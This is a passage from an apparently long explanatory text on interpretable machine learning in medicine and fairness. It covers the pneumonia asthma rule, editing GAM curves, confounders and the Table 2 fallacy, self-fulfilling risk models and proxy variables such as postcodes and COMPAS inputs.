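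All of these patients were treated in hospital, so the records could not show who would have survived at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) therefore assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have tested this assumption, but they considered it unethical because it would probably have sent some severely ill people home.

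Researchers compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a rule learner. The rule learner produced 738 rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict death", and a second program selected between 90 and 427 of them for each final model. The death rate among patients predicted to survive differed by less than one percentage point between methods.

Neither of these papers mentions the asthma rule. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it 20 years later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the 14,199 patients their AUC was higher by about 0.02. But the team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had too.

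The team could have corrected a network for asthma, for example by retraining it without that feature. They were more worried about similar patterns they didn't know of. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might rate pregnancy as protective, and nobody would notice. The team therefore went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight, but the team could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

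This caution meant giving up some accuracy. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a neural network performed best of 11 models on a separate set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. The paper argues that even small gains in accuracy would significantly improve care for such a common disease.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM to data from the same 14,199 patients, this time adding pairwise terms, each of which shows the joint effect of two features as a coloured map. The model had 56 terms, with one for each feature and ten for pairs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, higher than the 0.854 for a GAM without pairs, 0.846 for a random forest (a common black-box method) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk.

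### Was intensive care the reason?

According to Caruana and colleagues, patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that without intensive care, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die and 10% of those without it. Intensive care cuts either risk to a quarter, and it reaches 90% of patients with asthma but only 10% of the others. The death rates in the records are then

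with asthma: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

without asthma: 0.1 × 2.5% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.25%

A logistic regression with asthma as its only feature would give asthma a weight of −0.38. If nobody had received intensive care, the weight would have been +0.81. If a hospital used the first model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it would send home all the patients with asthma, and 20% of them would die.

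The 2015 paper presents the treatment explanation as fact, but the evidence for it is weaker than that implies. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They suggested that hospitals probably admitted patients with asthma at once, and that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. None of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received, so the team could not check these explanations in the data.

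The way hospitals choose whom to admit could produce the same pattern. If doctors admit people with asthma as a precaution, even when their pneumonia is mild, the patients with asthma in the records will be less ill on average than the others. They would die less often even without extra treatment. The models take account of vital signs and blood tests, which should remove part of this difference, but perhaps not all.

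Research on influenza gives some support to the doctors' suggestion that people with asthma get help sooner. Puja Myles and colleagues studied 1,520 patients admitted to British hospitals with pandemic flu in 2009 and 2010. About 11% of those with asthma needed intensive care or died, compared with 20% of the others. In their 2013 analysis, earlier admission and the use of inhaled steroids before admission accounted for much of the gap. The study fits the claim about intensive care less well, because patients with asthma were less likely to need intensive care or die, and most of the patients did not have pneumonia.

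The right weight on asthma depends on the explanation. If asthma patients are at high risk but intensive care offset that risk, an admission model needs a large positive weight on asthma. If hospitals were admitting asthma patients with milder cases, the right weight may be closer to zero.

### What readers noticed and what they missed

A readable model exposed a dangerous pattern that a black box would have hidden, which is the usual lesson from this case. Although the model contained dozens or hundreds of rules, people could spot the one about asthma because each rule made sense by itself. This property is closer to what Murdoch and colleagues call modularity than to sparsity.

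People could read the asthma rule easily and still be wrong to use it when deciding whom to admit. Caruana points out that the same rule would be correct for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, and patients with asthma did die less often. A hospital deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it. The rule is the same in both cases, so reading it more carefully would not show whether it predicts deaths with the usual care or without it.

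In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier and more aggressive care, and they propose removing or editing both terms if further investigation confirms this. The 1990s team had missed both problems. Caruana later explained that the rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain.

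People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they believed. A treatment effect that only shrinks a weight is much harder to notice. If intensive care had reached 60% of patients with asthma in the invented example, instead of 90%, their death rate would have been 11%, compared with 9.25% for the others, and asthma would have had a small positive weight of about 0.19. A doctor would probably have found that weight reasonable, but the model would still have predicted an 11% risk for patients whose risk without intensive care was 20%.

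The feature names may also be unreliable. The 1997 and 2015 papers list the same 46 features, except for two. The 2015 paper lists a history of chest pain where the 1997 paper lists "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that is a symptom of pneumonia itself. In 1996, Michael Fine, a doctor on the project, and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that pneumonia patients with this pain had about half the usual odds of dying. If the older name is right, the low risk has little to do with patients already being under a doctor's care for heart trouble.

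The other discrepancy is that the 1997 paper describes blood pressure as systolic and the 2015 paper describes it as diastolic. The 1997 description seems more likely to be right, because the database coded readings above 90 as normal, which makes sense only for systolic pressure. The 2015 paper compares the curve with the normal diastolic range of 60 to 80. If the pressure is systolic, a doctor who did the same would misjudge which readings are dangerous, even though the curve and its label are easy to read.

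### Repairing the asthma term

Analysts can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. If they delete it, patients with asthma get the same prediction as other patients with the same values on the remaining features. The deletion doesn't shift the overall level of predicted risk, because Caruana and colleagues adjust every term to average zero over the training patients.

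Deleting the asthma term is safer than keeping it, but the model still gets the risk wrong. If 10% of the patients in the invented example have asthma, a model without the term would predict a risk of about 9% for everyone, less than half the 20% that patients with asthma would face without intensive care. Somebody would have to set the weight to +0.81 to correct this. Nobody could estimate that weight from the records, because they don't show who received intensive care. Even if they did, the patients who received it might have differed from the rest in other ways, so the estimate could still be wrong.

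In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training, because this hides the problem from analysts and makes it harder to correct. The model can still learn the pattern through wheezing, another of the 46 features. Suppose that 60% of patients with asthma wheeze and 10% of the others do, and that wheezing makes no difference to the risk once the model includes asthma. If the analyst leaves asthma out, the death rate is about 8.2% among patients who wheeze and 9.1% among those who don't, so the model would learn that wheezing slightly lowers the risk. If the analyst instead trains with both features and then deletes the asthma term, wheezing keeps its weight of zero.

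This works less well when the records are incomplete. Suppose doctors recorded only half of the asthma cases. Among patients with no recorded asthma, 8.6% of those who wheeze die, compared with 9.2% of the rest. The model gives wheezing a small negative weight even though it also has a term for asthma, and deleting the asthma term does not remove that weight.

Accuracy on held-out patients can't show whether the repair is right either, because those patients received the same care as the patients in the training data. Only 6.5% of the patients with asthma in the records died, so a model that correctly put their risk without intensive care at 20% would look badly wrong.

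### When several curves share an effect

Caruana and colleagues warn readers not to interpret their curves as causal. Because the features are correlated, adding or removing some and retraining the model would change some of the other curves. Statisticians call this problem concurvity, the equivalent of collinearity for GAMs. It occurs when a combination of curves for other features can closely reproduce the curve for one feature.

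One feature in the pneumonia data is the number of diseases a patient has from a list of ten that includes asthma. The data also have a yes-or-no entry for each of the ten diseases, so the count is the sum of those entries. A patient's asthma entry therefore can't change while the count and the other nine entries stay the same.

This leaves the individual terms partly arbitrary. Suppose an analyst raises the term for each of the ten diseases by 0.3 and lowers the curve for the count by 0.3 per disease. Every patient's prediction stays the same, but an asthma term of −0.2 becomes +0.1. The training method picks one version, though both fit the data equally well. To find asthma's full effect on a prediction, a reader has to add the asthma term to the step in the count curve from one additional disease. Deleting only the asthma term leaves that step in the model.

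Overlapping counts are also prominent in Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, which they trained on about 196,000 patients with 3,956 features each. The model predicted return to hospital within 30 days with an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.752 for logistic regression. They argue that the model is intelligible despite its size because a doctor can sort its terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk.

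For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms were the number of hospital stays ever (40), in the last 12 months (19), in the last six months (10) and in the last three months (4). Together they multiply the odds of readmission by about three. Every stay in the last three months also counts towards the other three totals, so the terms are not four separate reasons, though a doctor might read them that way. The doctor can still see from the list that frequent recent stays explain much of the prediction, but the size of each term means much less. Anyone editing the model to reduce the influence of past stays would have to change all four terms.

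Concurvity can also make a model's estimates look more certain than they are. In 2003 Timothy Ramsay and colleagues showed that widely used software understated the uncertainty of GAM estimates linking air pollution to deaths, because pollution varied with the weather and the season. In 2023 Julien Siems and colleagues proposed penalizing correlations between the fitted curves, and reported that this reduced concurvity with little loss of accuracy. The penalty makes each curve easier to read on its own, but like the lasso penalty, it determines how the model divides a shared effect among correlated features.

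### Editing curves by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and other experts edit a GAM on screen. Users can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect. The program immediately recalculates accuracy for all cases, for the affected cases or for a subgroup such as women. It keeps a history of every edit, and users must confirm all their changes before saving the model.

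The team, which included Caruana, used it on the pneumonia model. They deleted the asthma effect, which they called a conservative edit because asthma arguably should raise the risk. On the age curve, the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100. A physician feared that this drop would deprive very old people of care, so the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. A panel comparing the affected patients with everyone else showed that the age edit mainly affected women, who live longer on average.

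That panel can help with correlated features. If an editor selects the patients with asthma, the panel lists the other features on which they differ most from the remaining patients, which might include wheezing. The editor still has to decide whether the terms for those features contain part of the same pattern.

Another edit to the age curve is harder to judge. Predicted risk jumped between ages 86 and 87, and the team smoothed the curve from 81 to 87 so that people just below the jump would not miss care. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues had suggested that the jump might be an artefact, or that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. If doctors do, smoothing the curve hides a sign of this from later readers.

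Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, describe what may be a similar effect in intensive care data. The predicted risk of death dipped near blood pressure readings of 175, 200 and 225. They think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which would lower the risk as it did for patients with asthma. But they also tested the same kind of model on simulated outcomes that followed a smooth curve, and it still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Some of the dips may therefore come from the training method.

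Experts can also disagree about what a curve should look like. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model of loan repayment in which applicants with almost no debt scored slightly worse than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought a model shouldn't lower people's scores for having no debt. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't rule out harmful or dishonest edits. An edited curve, like a coefficient whose sign an expert has fixed in advance, is no longer evidence about the data.

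### Do GAMs with fewer features help?

A shorter GAM gives an editor fewer curves to check, but it may leave out the one that would have revealed a problem. Chang and colleagues compared several ways of training GAMs on ten data sets, including the pneumonia records. The best methods were almost equally accurate but often produced different curves. On records of defendants in Broward County, one GAM showed no effect of race on predicted reoffending, while another of similar accuracy showed a strong effect.

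Chang and colleagues studied sparsity by comparing two versions of the same method. The dense version works through all the features in turn, and the sparse version always updates the feature whose curve will reduce the error most. On the Broward County data, the sparse version showed little or no effect of race or sex. They argue that stronger features correlated with race and sex can absorb these effects, which hides the bias without removing it.

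They also found that the sparse version did worse on some minority groups. Its average prediction error (measured by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes) was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the sparse version did better for the 11 Native American defendants. The evidence from a larger data set on income is a little stronger, with error 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

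But using few features doesn't always distort a GAM. When Chang and colleagues simulated outcomes from known curves, one of the two methods that recovered the curves best was sparse. The distortion seems to depend on how a method chooses its features as well as how many it uses.

On the pneumonia data, the sparse model had an AUC of 0.847, compared with 0.853 for the dense one. A team might readily accept that loss to get a simpler model. But if the simpler model left out asthma, the team would have no asthma curve to question, and the model could still learn part of the pattern from features such as wheezing.

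As an alternative to editing, *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the set of sparse GAMs that predict nearly as well as the best one, so that experts can look for one that also fits their knowledge. This should work well for details that the data barely determine, such as the drop in risk after age 100, which is based on very few patients. It is less promising for asthma, because patients with asthma did die less often in these hospitals, and a model that predicts those deaths accurately will tend to reproduce the pattern. Choosing among such models also can't show what would have happened to the same patients at home.

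## When can a coefficient be read as a cause?

"Patients with more X have a higher predicted risk" compares different patients, while "raising X raises risk" compares the same patients under two conditions, and nobody can observe both. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model in which people who take medication have a higher risk of death. The prediction may be accurate because sick people take more medication, but that doesn't mean patients would live longer if they stopped taking it.

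The coefficient on X can be read as X's effect on the outcome if X was assigned at random, as in a trial, because people with high and low X then differ in nothing else on average. Without random assignment, this reading is correct only if the model holds the right other variables fixed. Which variables those are depends on what causes what, and we can't determine that from the data alone.

### Confounders and mediators

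A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the simplest case of confounding, C affects both the feature and the outcome:

C → X, C → Y, X → Y

If a linear model leaves out C, the coefficient on X equals the effect of X plus an error. The error is the coefficient C would have had, multiplied by the average difference in C for each unit of X. In the invented town with the flu vaccine, frailty had a coefficient of 12 percentage points and the share of frail people was 0.6 higher among the vaccinated, so leaving out frailty added 7.2 percentage points to the coefficient on vaccination.

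A mediator needs the opposite treatment. It lies on the path from the feature to the outcome:

X → M → Y, X → Y

Suppose one more unit of salt raises blood pressure by 0.8, and one more unit of blood pressure raises a heart damage score by 0.5. Each unit of salt also raises the score by 0.1 in some other way, so its total effect is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. If nothing else affects both blood pressure and the heart, a regression on salt alone gives it a weight of 0.5, and adding blood pressure to the regression reduces that weight to 0.1. Both weights are correct, but a person deciding whether to eat less salt needs the total effect, 0.5.

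Now add U, a kidney disease that nobody has measured. It raises blood pressure and damages the heart, but is unrelated to how much salt people eat:

M = 0.8X + U

Y = 0.1X + 0.5M + U + noise

The total effect of salt is still +0.5, and a regression on salt alone still finds it. A regression on salt and blood pressure gives salt a weight of −0.7 and blood pressure a weight of 1.5. To see why, replace U in the second equation with M − 0.8X:

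Y = 0.1X + 0.5M + (M − 0.8X) + noise = −0.7X + 1.5M + noise

Among people with the same blood pressure, those who eat little salt have more kidney disease and therefore more heart damage. Blood pressure is both a collider and a mediator. Salt's weight of −0.7 is neither its total effect (0.5) nor its direct effect (0.1), and blood pressure's weight is three times its real effect.

The misleading formula also predicts much better. If X, U and the noise each have variance 1, salt alone explains 7% of the variation in heart damage, while salt and blood pressure together explain 71%. An analyst who chose between the two formulas by accuracy would pick the one in which salt appears to protect the heart.

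### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe their patients in Table 1 and list regression coefficients in Table 2. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn that readers tend to interpret all the coefficients in Table 2 the same way, although the coefficients may measure different kinds of causal effects.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke within ten years. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of infection, and that all three affect stroke:

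age → smoking → HIV → stroke, age → HIV, age → stroke, smoking → stroke

To estimate the effect of HIV, the analyst has to hold age and smoking fixed, since both are confounders. But HIV is a mediator for smoking, and smoking and HIV are both mediators for age. Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable that affects smoking and stroke, which changes the meaning of two of the three coefficients:

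| Coefficient | With no unmeasured causes | With an unmeasured cause of smoking and stroke |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Total effect |
| Smoking | Effect that doesn't work through HIV | Confounded |
| Age | Effect that works through neither smoking nor HIV | Biased, because smoking is now a collider |

The coefficient on HIV is sound in both cases, so a study can correctly estimate the effect it was designed to measure and still report two misleading numbers alongside it.

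Westreich and Greenland suggest a separate regression for each total effect. In the version without the unmeasured cause, the regression for HIV would include all three variables, the one for smoking would leave out HIV, and the one for age would include only age. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page on causal graphs, concludes that readers can usually interpret at most one coefficient in a regression as a total effect. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, says the other coefficients are not worth reporting.

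A risk score has to report all of its weights, because nobody can calculate a prediction without them. A short score also makes it tempting to read those weights as causal effects. If it gives two points for smoking and one for high blood pressure, a patient may well conclude that quitting smoking would do twice as much good as treating blood pressure. The points don't support that comparison, because any harm that smoking does by raising blood pressure is counted under blood pressure.

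### Dropping a confounder for the sake of sparsity

A penalty chosen for prediction may drop a confounder that is closely related to the treatment, because the treatment already carries most of the same information. *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen, 2012) shows that dropping the confounder can badly distort the estimated effect of the treatment.

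*Supplementary Appendix* (2013) explains the problem using a single control variable, in which case the lasso behaves like a strict significance test. Suppose a treatment has no effect. A control correlates with it at 0.8 and raises the outcome by 0.2 per standard deviation, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 cases, the control's estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.17. The test keeps the control only if its weight is at least 2.6 standard errors from zero, which happens in about 8% of samples. In the other 92%, the treatment's estimated weight picks up part of the control's effect and averages 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, with a standard error of 0.10. About a third of the time in those samples, an ordinary test at the 5% level would find a treatment effect that doesn't exist.

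Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen's remedy, double selection, has three steps:

1. Use the lasso to predict the treatment from the controls, and note which controls it keeps.
2. Use the lasso to predict the outcome from the controls, and note which it keeps.
3. Regress the outcome on the treatment and every control that either step kept, using ordinary least squares.

In the example, the first step finds a weight of about 0.8 with a standard error of 0.06, so it practically never drops the control. The final treatment estimate is then centred on zero, but its standard error rises to 0.17. In simulations with 100 cases and 200 controls, Belloni and colleagues found that the usual method, which selects controls only by how well they predict the outcome, could have ten times the bias of double selection.

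Belloni and colleagues also applied the method to a well-known claim by John Donohue and Steven Levitt that legal abortion reduced crime in the United States 15 to 25 years later. The original study controlled for eight factors, such as police numbers and poverty. Belloni and colleagues offered the lasso 251 possible controls for 576 observations, from 48 states over 12 years. For murder, the lasso kept eight controls when predicting changes in the abortion rate and none when predicting changes in the murder rate. An analyst who had chosen controls only by whether they predicted the murder rate would have dropped all eight. With the selected controls in the model, the estimates for murder and violent crime became so imprecise that they were compatible with large effects in either direction. The estimate for property crime stayed roughly the same but was no longer significant at the 5% level.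 Donohue and Levitt could still be right, but their conclusion depends on assuming that a state's starting conditions, such as its initial abortion rate, don't matter.

Double selection assumes that the treatment is as good as random once the measured controls are fixed, so it can't correct for an unmeasured confounder. It also assumes that a fairly small number of controls can remove nearly all of the confounding. The analyst also has to exclude mediators beforehand. In the salt example, the mediator is blood pressure, which predicts both salt intake and heart damage, so double selection would keep it and return the weight of −0.7. Even when these assumptions hold, the method supports a causal reading of only the treatment's coefficient. The controls' coefficients are as hard to interpret as the other entries in a Table 2.

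### How often do published studies confuse the two?

Ramspek and colleagues examined 180 observational studies published from January 2018 onward in leading journals in six medical fields. They judged that 46 of them (26%) confused prediction with causation. Of the 47 prediction studies, 14 (30%) interpreted predictors causally, often suggesting that patients could improve their prognosis by changing them. One of these, which presented a risk score for dementia, described a high body mass index as somewhat protective. Conversely, 25 of the 127 studies with a causal aim (20%) chose their control variables for their ability to predict the outcome, the practice that double selection is meant to replace.

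*Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher rate in research on drug-resistant tuberculosis, where 32 of 40 articles (80%) confused prediction with causality. Among 30 articles with a predictive question or method, 15 interpreted predictors causally and 19 proposed interventions to change them. Six of the seven articles with a causal question or method committed the Table 2 fallacy.

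The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Ramspek and colleagues sampled highly ranked journals and Romo and colleagues covered one narrow topic. In the Ramspek sample, the problem was less common in journals with more citations. Both reviews relied on judgement, and in the larger one a single person assessed most of the studies. The reviewers also judged only methods and wording, so some of the causal statements they counted may be true. For example, smoking both predicts and causes many diseases.

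Readers also confuse prediction with causation. Ramspek and colleagues cite a survey of 435 people at a blood transfusion conference, in which 60% agreed with a causal interpretation of a model that an algorithm had built for prediction.

### Models that change their own coefficients

Using a model can also make its coefficients out of date. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the people who benefit most.

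Suppose that half of the patients have fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 50% of them survive for six months, compared with 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours. Without it, only 30% of those with fast-growing tumours survive that long. Once the hospital uses the model and stops giving this group radiotherapy, average survival falls from 60% to 50%. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more, so anyone who checked only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved. In a logistic regression fitted to the new records, the weight on fast growth doubles from −0.85 to −1.69.

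The opposite can happen when a hospital treats the patients at highest risk. Suppose a feature marks people with a 30% risk of a heart attack, compared with 10% for everyone else, and the hospital uses the model to give them a new drug that halves their risk to 15%. In data collected after treatment begins, the feature's weight falls from 1.35 to 0.46, and the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If the hospital refitted the model on these data and trusted the smaller weight, it might stop giving the drug to people who need it, much as asthma looked harmless in the records of patients who had received hospital care.

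In both examples, checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They recommend testing such models in randomized trials that give only some doctors access to the model and compare how the two groups' patients fare.

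Self-fulfilling predictions can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a rule that denies patients a machine that oxygenates their blood if a model gives them less than a 10% chance of survival. If the machine improved enough to save these patients, the hospital might never find out, because its records would show none of them being treated with it.

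### Setting weights from causal evidence

One response is to build outside evidence about causes into the formula. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for deaths from heart disease. Before using any outcome data, the method sets a permitted direction or range for the weights of established risk factors, based on published studies. It then fits the weights within those limits and sets a weight to zero if the data contradict the permitted direction.

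They tested the method on 53,452 people from a lung-screening trial at 33 hospitals and on 6,814 adults from a separate heart study. When they trained models at a single hospital and tested them at the other 32, the constraints raised the average AUC from 0.656 to 0.725. With data from all 33 hospitals, the constrained model only matched unconstrained ones. The constraints seem to help accuracy mainly when there are few cases to learn from.

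The models differed more in what they implied about treatment. In the heart study, unconstrained machine-learning models predicted that lowering cholesterol would increase risk for between 46% and 100% of participants, depending on the model. Doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk, and serious illness can also lower cholesterol, so a low reading is partly a sign of high risk. In the constrained model, lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L multiplied risk by 0.865, almost exactly the 0.86 found in randomised trials.

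That match reflects the published evidence more than what the model learned from patients. When Lai and colleagues fixed the directions of the weights in the heart study but not their ranges, the method set the weights on six established risk factors, including total cholesterol, to zero in 63% to 85% of fits. The positive weight on cholesterol therefore came largely from the limits. The limits can also introduce the Table 2 fallacy, since a published risk ratio may depend on which other variables the original study held fixed. A formula that contains both body weight and blood pressure will still understate the benefit of losing weight if part of that benefit comes from lower blood pressure.

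### Is a causal reading necessary?

Defenders of a predictive formula can reply that ranking people by risk doesn't require reading its coefficients as causes. Ramspek and colleagues agree that predictors don't need to be causes, and that researchers should judge a prediction model by how well it predicts for new patients. The formula with −0.7 on salt is better at finding people with heart damage, and a clinic could use it to decide whom to examine first without believing that salt is good for the heart.

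This is a good defence as long as circumstances stay the same. If a new drug stopped kidney disease from damaging the heart, the correct weights would change from −0.7 and 1.5 to 0.1 and 0.5, and the old formula would rank people badly. Ramspek and colleagues note that including known causes may help a model work in new settings. The defence is weaker when doctors use the ranking to decide who gets treatment, because the people at highest risk aren't always those who benefit most. The radiotherapy model ranked patients correctly, but using it led the hospital to withhold treatment from the wrong group. For such decisions, Ramspek and colleagues point to models that predict each patient's outcome under different treatments, which require causal assumptions from the start.

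Researchers can also use predictive formulas to find possible causes to investigate, but a misleading coefficient can waste their time or do harm. Romo and colleagues report that misread predictive studies contributed to the belief that smoking protects people from the COVID-19 virus, which led to unproductive research into nicotine and possibly to more smoking. Similarly, someone who read the −0.7 as a causal effect might propose a trial of a high-salt diet. A researcher who first drew the causal graph would see that an unmeasured disease could explain the minus sign, and could test people's kidneys before starting such a trial.

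## Can a variable left out of the formula still drive its predictions?

In the salt example, nobody had measured kidney disease, but it still affected the predictions through blood pressure. A proxy variable is a feature that carries information about a variable missing from the model. If the missing variable is a confounder, a proxy can make a coefficient misleading. When a lender or court deletes race, sex or age from its data to make a model fair, proxies can still carry that information into the predictions.

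*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, a 2025 paper on data bias and the EU's AI Act, explains why deleting a variable often fails to remove its influence. Names on job applications can reveal gender, and so can a combination of features such as a person's browsing history. When other data also contain the deleted information, this is usually called redundant encoding. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that has no data on skin colour but predicts loan defaults from postcodes.

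A single feature can stand in for the missing variable, as the postcode does here. Several features that are each only weakly related to it can also reconstruct it together. Sometimes the outcome itself is a stand-in, because the model predicts something easy to record, such as medical spending, instead of what its users want to know, such as how ill a patient is.

### One postcode or nine weak clues

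Suppose borrowers belong to two groups of equal size, and 40% of group A and 20% of group B fail to repay their loans. There are two types of postcode, and a borrower's postcode type matches their group 90% of the time. If postcode makes no difference to repayment within either group, a model that uses only the postcode predicts

A-type postcode: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%

B-type postcode: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%

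The difference of 16 points equals 80% of the gap between the groups, although the formula doesn't include group membership. The average predictions for the two groups differ by less, 36.4% against 23.6%, because a tenth of each group lives in the other type of postcode. A member of group B in an A-type postcode gets a prediction of 38%, nearly twice group B's actual rate.

Nine yes-or-no features could replace the postcode, even if each matches the group only 70% of the time. If they are independent of one another within each group, a simple majority vote among them matches the group 90% of the time, as often as the postcode did. Someone checking the features one by one would find only moderate correlations of 0.4 with group membership. A short formula is less prone to this problem, since a majority vote among three such features would match the group only 78% of the time.

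But a short formula can also give a proxy more influence by leaving out a relevant feature. Suppose repayment depends on savings. Half of the borrowers without savings default, compared with 10% of those with savings, whatever their group. If 75% of group A and 25% of group B have no savings, the default rates are again 40% and 20%. The postcode adds no information to a model that includes savings. If the model omits savings, the postcode becomes informative, and a borrower in group A who has savings but lives in an A-type postcode gets a predicted default risk of 38% instead of 10%.

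Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a general result of this kind and conclude that simplifying a prediction function turns a group's disadvantage into bias against that group. In the example, the disadvantage is that fewer people in group A have savings. Including savings widens the gap between the groups' average predictions to the full 20 points, but each borrower's prediction then depends on their own savings rather than their neighbours'.

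### Two features in place of 137

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested how much the 137 inputs of COMPAS, the proprietary risk tool, add to its predictions. As *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes, they recruited 400 people online, showed each person 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

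Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression to the seven characteristics in the descriptions. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019), it was 66.6% accurate, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A second regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions nearly matched COMPAS in accuracy and bias.

The bias here is a difference in error rates. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk by COMPAS, as *Algorithmic fairness* recounts. So a formula with two familiar inputs, neither of them race, makes errors about as unequal as those of COMPAS.

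The formula doesn't show why its error rates differ by race. One possibility is that previous convictions partly reflect how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. Another is that the groups differ in age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that a model based entirely on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. This can happen even if age reveals little about race. Suppose a rule labels everyone under 30 high-risk, and that among people who don't reoffend, 60% of one group and 30% of another are under 30. If the groups are the same size, the rule wrongly flags twice as many people in the first group, even though being under 30 has a correlation of only about 0.3 with group membership. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that a feature is a proxy for race.

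### Selecting on hair length

A model can also use proxies because its designers wanted equal outcomes. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied training methods that use gender to fit a model but withhold it when the model makes predictions. If the other features x determine gender exactly, so that gender = g(x), then

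f(x, gender) = f(x, g(x))

The version on the right has no gender term but makes exactly the same decisions.

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants to show what happens when the features reveal gender only partly. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and five for women. Women also had longer hair on average. A standard method for equalising the two hiring rates nearly did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough. Hair length doesn't help predict past hiring once experience is known, so an ordinary model would not need it, but this method gave it a weight to meet the requirement for equal rates.

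Lipton and colleagues then used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so they added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Other features, such as country and interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the method changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

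Without any correction, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The method raised this to at most 77.6%. Setting a separate admission threshold for each gender raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy. Two thresholds are also easier to understand than a weight on hair length, although the law may forbid an employer or university to use them.

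### When the outcome is a proxy

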